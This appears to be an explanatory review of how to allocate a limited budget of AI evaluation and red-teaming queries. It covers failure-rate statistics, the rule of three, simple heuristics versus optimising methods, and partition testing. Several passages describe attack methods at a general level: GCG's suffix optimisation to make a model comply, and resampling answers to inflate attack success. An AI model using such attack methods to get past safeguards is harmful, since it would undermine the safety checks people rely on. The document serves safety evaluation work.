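# Simple and Optimising Strategies for AI Evaluation and Red-Teaming When the Test Distribution Is Uncertain

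## Testing an AI system with a limited budget

AI evaluation is the practice of running an AI system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs, usually to decide whether the system is fit for release. Each test takes computing time, money, and work by the person or program that grades the answer. Evaluators can therefore test only a tiny share of the inputs users might enter, and they must choose which ones. They can draw inputs at random, or they can use a search algorithm or a statistical model fitted to earlier results to find more useful tests. It is unclear whether these more complex methods are worth the extra effort, especially when nobody knows what users will ask.

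Suppose a team is about to release a general assistant and can run only 3,000 test queries first. The team has chat logs from an older product, a couple of public benchmarks (fixed collections of test items with a scoring rule) and a folder of known attacks. It expects the users to be students, programmers and people with medical worries, in proportions it can only guess at, plus a few people who will try to misuse the assistant. The mix of inputs the team tries is the test distribution, and the mix the assistant will receive in real use is the deployment distribution, which the team knows only roughly.

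Part of the budget may go on red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make the system behave badly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teamers often want only an "existence proof", a single example of bad behaviour. Red-teamers increasingly also report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a method obtains a harmful answer.

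Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults. An assistant that accepts any text has too many possible inputs to test them all, so in practice "exhaustive evaluation" means running every item of a benchmark or every attack in a library. This can still miss failures, because most chat models generate their answers partly at random, and a prompt that got a harmless reply once may get a harmful one on a later try.

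### Estimating a failure rate and finding a failure

The team might want to know how often the assistant will fail, or whether it can fail in some particular way. These aims need different tests. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) drew this distinction for ordinary software. In "debug testing", the tester looks for failures so that programmers can fix them. In "operational testing", the tester draws inputs with the frequencies of real use and records any failures to estimate reliability in service.

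A made-up case shows how much finding failures can differ from estimating how often they occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks about a child's dose of some medicine, and the assistant gets half of those wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 requests will contain about three dosing questions and has a 78% chance of showing at least one failure. A tester who suspects a problem with dosing and writes ten such questions has a 99.9% chance, with one three-hundredth as many requests. But the tester's raw result, about five failures in ten, is far too high as an estimate of the overall rate. To convert it, the tester would have to know what share of real requests concern dosing and how often the assistant fails on everything else.

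Real figures show similar gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares ordinary ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had already made a model misbehave. For GPT-5.4, graders marked 6.7% of answers to the challenging prompts as unsafe for sexual content. In real traffic the rate was 110.2 per 100,000 turns, or about 0.11%, which is roughly sixty times lower. The challenging prompts can also understate the failure rate. For non-violent wrongdoing they produced no failures, while real traffic produced 11.4 per 100,000 turns.

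Targeted testing can also mislead a team about what to repair. Frankl and colleagues showed that the method most likely to find at least one failure does not always produce the most reliable program, because it may find many faults that users would almost never encounter. This result depends on their stated assumption that a fault's importance is how much it adds to the failure rate, regardless of how bad each failure is. If one rare answer could do grave harm, a team may reasonably prefer the search that finds it, even if that search gives a useless estimate of the overall failure rate.

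### Simple and optimising strategies

A simple strategy fits few or no parameters. The simplest is random sampling. Another is an even split, in which the evaluator lists categories of input and draws the same number of inputs from each. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, describes uniform draws of this sort as a way to screen a system broadly. A simple strategy may also use a cue, which is an observable feature that predicts where failures lie. For example, an evaluator can use past success rate as the only cue and try known attacks in a fixed order, starting with those that succeeded most often.

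An optimising strategy fits a model or uses feedback to make each test as informative, or as likely to expose a failure, as possible. Adaptive testing uses a statistical model to re-estimate the system's ability after every answer, then chooses the next question based on that estimate. Fifty questions chosen this way can match the decision accuracy of thousands given uniformly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the same textbook. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimising strategy for attacks, edits a string of characters at the end of a harmful request over hundreds of steps to make the target more likely to comply.

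Simple strategies can be useful even when the budget allows for more complex ones, because ignoring some of the available information can reduce error when the rest is noisy.

### Risk and uncertainty

How much an optimiser can gain depends on what the evaluator knows about future inputs. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, typically because the situation is too unusual to group with others. For a tester, risk means knowing the possible inputs and their probabilities.

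A team that updates an established chatbot for the same users faces something fairly close to what Knight called risk, because it can sample last month's logs. Its situation is much nearer to uncertainty if it gives the chatbot new tools or expects attackers to adapt. Most teams are somewhere in between, and Knight acknowledged that the difference is not absolute.

Under risk, an optimising strategy can weight each test by how often its subject will come up. Under uncertainty, it has to use a guess, and a wrong guess will put too many tests on some subjects and too few on others. Random sampling has a similar problem because the sample has to be drawn from some list. A random sample of old logs, for example, gives sound estimates about those logs, but not necessarily about future use. Splitting tests evenly across categories doesn't require frequencies, but it does require a list of categories,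 and any category missing from the list gets no tests.

### What a random sample can detect

Suppose the system fails on a share p of inputs, and the evaluator draws n of them independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 95%. The table compares the team's budget with the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The last column comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

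| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 520 tests | Chance in 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40.6% | 95.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.1% | 25.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 299,572 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, detecting it takes ten times as many queries. The team's 3,000 queries are more than enough to detect failures that occur in 1 in 100 queries, just enough at 1 in 1,000, and nearly useless at 1 in 100,000.

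Measuring a change in the failure rate takes more prompts than detecting a failure. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so the whole budget of 3,000 prompts is too small for even one version.

Now suppose that all n tests pass. How high could the failure rate still be? Find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

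(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". The bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%; at any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from new keyhole operations. For AI tests, no failures in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and none in 3,000 gives 0.1%. After 3,000 prompts, the team could say that the failure rate is "probably below 1 in 1,000", which is a weaker claim than "we found no failures" suggests.

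The bound also needs conditions that real test sets often break:

- The tests must be independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a system that passes one will tend to pass its siblings. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the team's 3,000 prompts are worth about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation.)
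- The bound covers one kind of failure, named in advance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) makes the case for allowing for multiplicity when many possible failures are absent from a sample. The crudest allowance splits the 5% error among the kinds. For twenty kinds that gives ln(400)/n, or about 6/n, which is twice the single bound.
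- The reader must know n, and what counted as one trial. A reported 0% with no denominator might be a rounded figure, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out.
- The bound applies to the test distribution. It says nothing about deployment without some reason to think the two are alike.

The independence condition matters most for optimising strategies. If a red-teamer sends a hundred probes and shapes each one by the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, so a failed search does not justify a bound of 3/100. It can still be strong evidence. If a search would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed search cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A random sample would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure for the same effect, if "unsafe" meant a failure rate of 1 in 1,000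 and "acceptable" meant half that. But somebody has to measure both percentages, and measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to have the flaw. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the search's success rate on them.

### Comparing strategies fairly

An evaluator has to give an optimising strategy and a simple one the same budget before claiming that the optimising one is better. Some published comparisons have not done this. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% against 31% for GCG on the same model. Generation Exploitation had sampled 392 answers per request, under 49 settings of the model, and submitted the most promising one for judging. GCG had spent 500 steps improving its suffix and then got a single answer. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance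 of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the difference in scores may be due more to the number of attempts than to the attacks themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its intermediate suffixes worked.

The budget should also include the work of setting up a test. An adaptive test draws on a bank of questions whose difficulty has already been measured by running them on many other models. If a bank holds 2,000 questions and its builders calibrated it on 20 models, they used 40,000 queries before the first real test. A 50-question test uses 1,950 fewer queries than running the whole bank, so the total saving exceeds the set-up queries at about the twenty-first system. Building a bank is therefore worthwhile for an organisation that tests every new release, but a team with one assistant and 3,000 queries can use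 an adaptive test only if someone else has built a bank and will share it. Computing time and human grading should be counted in the same way.

Both strategies also need the same judge of failure. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for identical scoring criteria and graders whenever outputs are compared. Even an identical judge can bias the comparison. If a judge catches a share T of true failures and wrongly flags a share F of harmless answers, the measured failure rate is T·a + F·(1 − a), where a is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge misses more failures in the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers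 in the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen when comparing strategies. For example, an attack that appends gibberish may draw confused replies, which some judges mistake for harmful ones. Having people check a sample of verdicts for each strategy would reveal the problem.

Finally, the evaluator should compare the strategies on conditions that neither was tuned on. The International Network calls reporting results on the data used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests, as a rough starting point, keeping 20–30% of items back for the final run. This guards against a strategy that is fitted to the quirks of particular items. It does much less against distribution shift, where a method is used in conditions different from those it was built on, because the held-back items come from the same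 source as the rest. A team unsure of its future users would learn more from testing on a model, a family of attacks or a period of traffic that played no part in the tuning.

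## Theory of when simple decision rules match complex ones

Psychologists and statisticians have compared simple rules with complex ones for decades, mostly in tasks such as predicting house prices or judging which patients are in danger. The theory that explains their results goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, who proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose information and computing power are limited (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) treats limits on computation as part of the definition of a rational choice, much as an animal's top speed limits what it can choose to do.

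Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the decision-maker's abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that most researchers had studied only the decision-maker. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues studied the structure of the task in a research programme they called "ecological rationality". A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment, meaning the options, the cues and how the cues relate to the outcome. The same rule can therefore do well in one environment and badly in another.

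### Four simple rules

Take-the-best chooses which of two options has the higher value on some measure. It has three steps:

1. Rank the cues by validity, which is C/(C + W). Here C is the number of correct choices a cue makes in past pairs where it favours one option, and W is the number of wrong ones.
2. Go down the list until a cue favours one of the two options.
3. Choose that option and ignore all the remaining cues. If no cue favours either option, guess.

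Gigerenzer and Goldstein used take-the-best to judge which of two German cities has more people. Whether a city has hosted an exposition is a cue with a validity of 91%, and whether it has a football team in the top league is one with a validity of 87%. If neither city is the national capital or an exposition site, but only one has a team, take-the-best picks that city, even if the other has a university and a stop on the intercity railway.

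Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. In the same example, it chooses the city with the university and the railway stop, by two cues to one. Using it requires knowing which way each cue points but not how strong it is. The idea is older than Gigerenzer's programme. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace it to Dawes and Corrigan, who showed in 1974 that equal weights sometimes predict better than weights fitted to data.

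A fast-and-frugal tree sorts a case into a category by asking a few yes/no questions, and the answer to any one of them can decide the category. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a tree for heart attack patients. If a patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If not, and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For older patients, the doctor checks for a fast heart rhythm called sinus tachycardia, which means high risk. The tree classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used many more measurements. Todd and Gigerenzer add that building such a tree can take a lot of computation, even if using it is simple.

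The fourth rule, 1/N, divides money equally among N investments. The best-known alternative is Harry Markowitz's mean–variance portfolio, which uses past returns to calculate the "optimal" share for each investment. With 25 investments, this requires estimating 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, whereas 1/N requires no estimates. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) cites work in which 1/N earned better returns.

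Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI testing. Dividing tests evenly across prompt categories is 1/N. Running known attacks in order of past success resembles the ranking step of take-the-best. Starting with the inputs on which a classifier is least confident is a single-cue rule.

### Prediction contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran their contest on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Nine yes/no cues described each city. They simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different shares of the cue values. They compared take-the-best with several methods that use every cue, including multiple regression, which fits a weight to each cue while allowing for correlations among them.

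| Method | Correct choices, averaged over levels of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Tallying weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Tallying | 65.6% |

Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 cue values for each pair of cities, and ignoring the rest barely reduced its accuracy. However, the regression was fitted to the populations of the same cities it then compared, so these figures don't measure how well any method predicts new cases.

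In an early round of this contest, a rule that always started with whichever cue had settled the previous pair beat its rivals by about ten percentage points. It won because the pairs came in a systematic order, starting with the largest city against all the others. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein put the pairs in random order, the rule scored slightly below take-the-best.

Parpart, Jones and Love did use held-out data in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, where they compared how well take-the-best and regression predicted which of two houses had sold for more. They used 22 houses described by ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms and the current taxes. They fitted both methods to 20 of the 231 possible pairs, tested them on the other 211, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Take-the-best predicted better with 20 training pairs, but regression predicted better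 with 100. The training and test pairs shared houses, so this tested the methods more on new pairings than on new houses.

Predicting the future is a harder test of a simple rule. Gigerenzer describes a study by Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) of how companies judge which customers will buy again. Experienced managers assumed that anyone who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This one-cue rule predicted later purchases more accurately than a standard statistical model that used the same information and more.

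### Bias and variance

How can a rule predict better by using less? Imagine fitting a rule many times, each time to a new random sample from the same source. Its expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between a rule's average prediction and the true value. Variance is how much its predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict. Fitting more parameters tends to lower bias but raise variance, while a larger sample lowers variance. A rule with nothing fitted has no variance, so its expected squared error is lower than a fitted rule's whenever its squared bias is smaller than the fitted rule's squared bias plus variance.

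In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs 20 tests in each of ten categories of request to estimate how often an assistant fails in each. The true failure rates average 10%, and their root-mean-square difference from that average is 3 percentage points.

One method estimates each category's rate from its own 20 tests. These estimates are unbiased, but their variance is about 0.1 × 0.9/20 = 0.0045, so the typical error is 6.7 percentage points. The simpler method pools all 200 tests and uses the overall rate for every category. The pooled estimate is biased for almost every category, with an average squared bias of 0.03² = 0.0009, but its variance is only 0.00045. Its typical error is √(0.0009 + 0.00045), or 3.7 points.

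| Typical error, in percentage points | 20 tests per category | 200 tests per category | 200 tests per category, then the rates change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| One pooled rate | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Separate estimates become the better choice at about 90 tests per category. The last column shows the effect of instability, in which a change in users or in the assistant after testing shuffles the same ten rates at random among the categories. The separate estimates then accurately describe differences that existed before the change but no longer do. The pooled rate does no worse than before because the overall average has not changed. More testing before the change would barely improve the separate estimates, since most of their error now comes from the shuffle.

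The decomposition doesn't cover this last case because, as Gigerenzer points out, it assumes a stable population and random samples, which involve only a minimal form of uncertainty. In slides for an invited talk, he therefore recommended testing methods "out-of-population" as well as out-of-sample, and suggested that complex models will probably predict well in stable situations and simple ones in uncertain, changing ones.

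### Conditions that favour simple rules

A rule with low variance can still predict poorly if its bias is large. Take-the-best has no more bias than a weighted sum of all the cues when the two always make the same choice. The simplest case is when one cue dominates.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide which of two groups of prompts to test first, and has three yes/no cues for where failures lie: whether the model has low confidence, whether the topic is unusual and whether the prompts are long. A weighted sum gives these cues weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the model has low confidence on only one group, that group scores at least 4 and the other at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the groups tie on confidence but differ on topic, the choice depends on the topic, because 2 is more than 1. Take-the-best, which chooses by the first cue that differs between the groups, therefore always agrees with the weighted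 sum if it uses the cues in the same order. This holds whenever each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, and Gigerenzer calls such weights "noncompensatory".

If the weights are instead 3, 2 and 2, the two rules can disagree. A group with only low confidence scores 3, while a group with an unusual topic and long prompts scores 4. Take-the-best picks the low-confidence group and the weighted sum picks the other. Such conflicts can still be rare. If all combinations of the three cues are equally common, this one occurs in 1 pair out of 32.

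Take-the-best and any weighted sum with positive weights also choose the same option when it is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. A weaker condition, "cumulative dominance", compares running totals down the list of cues. For example, if there are three cues, and one option has only the first while the other has only the second, their running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1. The first option is ahead at the first cue and never behind, so take-the-best chooses it, and so does any weighted sum whose positive weights decrease down the list.

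These conditions are common. Gigerenzer reports that Şimşek (2013) checked 51 real data sets from fields including medicine, business and ecology. In half of them, at least one of the three conditions held for 90% or more of the pairs. That 90% figure rose to 97% when Şimşek turned numerical cues into yes/no ones. In most data sets, then, the extra cues could change only a small share of decisions. The decisions may still be wrong. If the weighted sum is a poor guide, take-the-best will make the same mistakes.

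Hertwig and colleagues list further features that affect how well simple rules perform. Four matter most for an evaluator:

- Redundant cues. If two cues nearly always agree, the second adds little once the first has been used. Regression also struggles to tell their effects apart. With two cues that have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each fitted weight is about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Redundancy can hurt tallying, however, because three versions of the same cue get three votes.
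- Few observations. Small samples leave fitted weights with high variance. They can also put the cues in the wrong order, so take-the-best isn't immune.
- Low predictability. When even the best cues say little about the outcome, a flexible model has more noise to fit.
- Instability. A change in conditions makes finely fitted differences out of date. A simple rule survives only if its own cue still works. If low confidence stops predicting errors after an update, a rule that uses nothing else will fail completely.

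### The Bayesian criticism

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat ordinary regression but reject the usual explanation. They argue that ignoring information is hardly ever the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they act like strong prior beliefs that happen to be roughly right.

Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimise

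squared error on the training data + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief, held before seeing the data, that the weights are probably close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the forecaster knows whether each cue is positively or negatively related to the outcome. As the prior grows infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. The choice depends only on which of two options scores higher, so equal weights lead to the same choices however small they are, and the model becomes tallying. A different prior, which suppresses information about the correlations among cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way, provided the strongest single cue makes the final choice.

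A range of models with moderately strong priors lies between ordinary regression and the heuristics. The three researchers tested that range on 20 data sets that earlier studies had used to promote heuristics. Models in the middle did best on all 20, at every training sample size. Tallying even lost to the regression end of the range when the researchers supplied the correct direction of each cue. This suggests that tallying had done well earlier partly because regression got some directions wrong in small samples.

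The evaluator with ten categories can also start from the pooled rate and move each category's estimate part of the way towards that category's own result. With 20 tests per category, moving about 18% of the way is best, and the typical error is 3.4 points, compared with 3.7 for the pooled rate. With 200 tests per category, moving 69% of the way is best, and the typical error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for separate estimates.

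Earlier critics had questioned whether the rivals in these contests were strong enough. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, repeated the city contest with a small neural network, a decision-tree algorithm and two methods that compare each new pair with stored examples. Take-the-best was ahead when training data were scarce and almost level when they were plentiful, but the scores were so close that they thought the task a poor way to tell the methods apart. They also cite simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression beat take-the-best on small samples, where the heuristic should have its greatest advantage. Beating ordinary regression is therefore weak evidence of how a simple rule would compare with a well-regularised model (one with a sensible penalty on its weights).

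### Knowing the environment in advance

The Bayesian result depends on having the right prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength of prior by looking at accuracy on the test pairs, and took the cue directions from the full data sets. A forecaster has to settle both beforehand. Suppose the evaluator believes that the ten failure rates typically differ from their average by 10 points, when the true figure is 3. With 20 tests per category, the evaluator would move each estimate 71% of the way towards the category's own result. The typical error would be 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the crude pooled rate. The pooled rate is also more accurate if the rates change places after 200 tests, with an error of 3.1 points against 4.0 for the middle option, which was the best before the change.

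Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, make a broader version of this reply. They object that the Bayesian analysis covers only a few basic heuristics, in simple problems where the possible states and outcomes are already known. They argue that if nobody can list what might happen, an optimal answer is ill-defined and probabilities may lose their meaning. This is a fair objection to the claim that some prior always beats a heuristic in practice, but it is no reason to expect a particular heuristic to do well. An evaluator who can't list the possible failures will also have trouble finding cues for them.

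Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tried to reconcile the two sides. The paper proves that an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop looking at cues after a limited number of good ones, if it gives enough weight to extreme possibilities about that reliability. Under a stronger condition, the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best. The proof penalises the agent for becoming more committed to a view of its own reliability. A standard Bayesian agent faces no such penalty, so the theorem will persuade only readers who accept the penalty.

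Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models, varying how long they reasoned before answering. On questions with deep uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This is evidence that more processing can make AI answers worse, but the experiment did not involve choosing tests.

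*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) uses human judgements to reconcile heuristics with Bayesian inference. People watched components switch on and off and inferred the causal links between them. A form of approximate Bayesian inference using only simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristic accounts did. This supports a link between heuristics and Bayesian inference in people, but it doesn't show that their judgements were accurate.

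Even supporters of heuristics have trouble predicting which rule will perform best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein admitted that they could not know beforehand which small variations would succeed. While their article was in proof, they learned that regression did slightly better if it predicted the cities' ranks instead of their populations. Gigerenzer later advised using take-the-best if one of the three conditions for agreement holds. But to check whether one cue outweighs the others, an evaluator must estimate the weights, often from the same small sample that made a simple rule attractive.

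One way around this is to learn about the environment from another source. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes using language models to generate large numbers of realistic tasks, then training a model on them so that it learns their typical structure. This replaces hand-designed rules for each task. An evaluator could try something similar with simulated user requests, but the prior would be only as good as the simulation.

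### Applying the theory to AI tests

This theory was developed from work on human judgement and statistical prediction. That it also applies to choosing AI tests is an inference, which has to be tested in experiments on AI systems. There are reasons to think it might not apply.

In the contests, every method received its data and then made predictions, whereas an evaluator chooses which data to collect. If an adaptive strategy starts with a wrong estimate of where the failures are, early results can correct the estimate and redirect the remaining tests, which is not possible for a regression fitted once to a fixed sample. Optimising strategies may therefore do better in testing than the contests suggest, although feedback can also lead them to concentrate tests on a chance cluster of early failures.

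An AI evaluator may also have thousands of results from earlier models, compared with the 20 or 100 training pairs in the house-price contest. This should favour complex methods, except when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a model that has to learn what failures look like would get only about three examples from 3,000 random tests.

Red-teaming involves an opponent, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules of thumb fail in competitive settings: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents make a situation less predictable, and that greater uncertainty generally favours simple rules. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) investigated this with a computer tournament in which ten strategies, from very simple rules to the full game-theoretic solution, played each other in 969 environments. But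 these were one-shot games, so players could not study an opponent's habits. Developers and attackers meet repeatedly, and a developer who knows that an evaluator always tries the same attacks in the same order can train the system to resist exactly those attacks.

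## Probability analysis of random and systematic testing

Much of software engineers' theory about choosing tests concerns whether systematic testing has any advantage over random testing. In two textbooks of the late 1970s, Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) review the simulations and proofs that followed in *Proportional sampling strategy*. Most of the mathematics uses only failure rates and numbers of tests, so it can also describe tests of an AI system.

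### Random testing and partition testing

The systematic method in this debate is partition testing, a form of stratified sampling. The tester divides all possible inputs into groups, for example by the program feature each input uses, and runs at least one test from every group. Ideally, either all the inputs in a group would fail or none would, so a single test would be enough, but real groups are rarely that uniform.

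If group i has failure rate pᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − pₖ)^nₖ.

Random testing with the same total number of tests, n, finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall failure rate.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing by simulation. They divided the inputs of imaginary programs into 25 or 50 groups and gave partition testing one test per group. In each group, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly all inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing, even though these conditions should have suited it. With 25 groups, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Random testing would take less effort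 if dividing up the inputs took more work than running seven extra tests.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation with many other settings. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. A simpler model of theirs helps explain why. Suppose the inputs are divided into K groups of equal size, and the program fails on every input in one group and on none in the others. Partition testing with one test per group always finds the failure. Each random test has a 1/K chance of landing in the bad group, so K random tests find the failure with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which is about 63% when K is large. The gap between 100% and about 63% is the biggest advantage partition testing can have in this model.

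Hamlet and Taylor also criticised the original simulation because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should. When they made the groups with high failure rates harder for a random test to hit, random testing fell to 77% of partition testing's effectiveness in the worst case. They concluded that partition testing gains only by putting more tests where failures are likely, and that a few groups with failure rates far above average are more useful than many uniform groups with ordinary rates. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator who sorts prompts into 200 topics will gain little unless the model fails much more often on some topics than on others.

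### Even and proportional splits

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation to show that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. The result depends on whether the partition concentrates failures in certain groups and whether those groups get enough tests.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tests for an assistant that fails on 1% of all requests. General questions make up 90% of requests and medical questions the other 10%. The failure rate is about 1.1% on general questions if all the failures are there, or 10% on medical questions if they are all there instead. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

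| How the evaluator chooses 100 tests | All failures in general questions | All failures in medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63% | 63% |
| 90 general, 10 medical | 63% | 65% |
| 80 general, 20 medical | 59% | 88% |
| 50 general, 50 medical | 43% | 99.5% |

The even split is almost certain to succeed if the failures are in the small group, but it does much worse than random testing if they are in the large one. The 90/10 split, which matches the groups' shares of requests, is at least as good as random testing in both cases.

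This holds for any number of groups and any pattern of failures. Write wᵢ for group i's share of requests, and give that group n × wᵢ tests. The chance that every test passes is then

[(1 − p₁)^w₁ × (1 − p₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − pₖ)^wₖ]^n.

The part in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. For random testing, the corresponding quantity is 1 − p, the weighted arithmetic mean of the same rates. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean with the same weights, so a proportional split is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two means are equal when all groups have the same failure rate.

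Chen and Yu published this result in 1994, and in 2000 they proved that proportional allocation is the only split with this guarantee for every program. It is therefore the only option for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are and wants never to do worse than random testing.

Allocating tests in exact proportion to group size often requires fractions of a test. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every group one test, then repeatedly adding a test to whichever group has the fewest tests for its size. The tester can also divide the inputs into as many equal groups as there are tests and run one test from each. On published programs with planted errors, this improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

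Simeon Ntafos objected that proportional allocation makes partition testing imitate random testing, and that the gain is usually tiny. The table supports his point about the gain, since the 90/10 split gains at most two percentage points. Chen and colleagues reply that they never called proportional allocation the best split. They recommend it to testers who have no information about the failures, and accept that other testers may do better by taking a risk.

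Suppose the evaluator is sure that all the failures are in one of the two groups but doesn't know which. The even split is more likely to find a failure than the 90/10 split if the probability that the failures are medical is above about 3 in 8. The 80/20 split is also more likely to find one than the 90/10 split if that probability is above about 16%. Even a weak cue can therefore justify a modest tilt towards the suspect group.

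Some failures also do more harm than others. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Tsoukalas and colleagues that set the number of tests in each group in proportion to the group's share of use multiplied by the harm from a failure there. If a wrong medical answer did nine times as much harm as a wrong general one, this rule would split the 100 tests evenly.

### The cost of each test

These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but each systematic test usually takes longer because the tester has to work out what to test. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much longer a systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

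The analysis favours systematic testing by assuming an ideal technique. The technique divides the inputs into perfectly uniform groups and tests each group exactly once, in random order, so it would eventually prove the program correct or find every error. Each of its tests takes c units of time, compared with one unit for a random test. Random testing reaches new groups quickly at first but then increasingly revisits old ones, while the systematic technique covers new groups at a steady rate. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units and the systematic technique 40%. Both have covered 80% after about 160 units.

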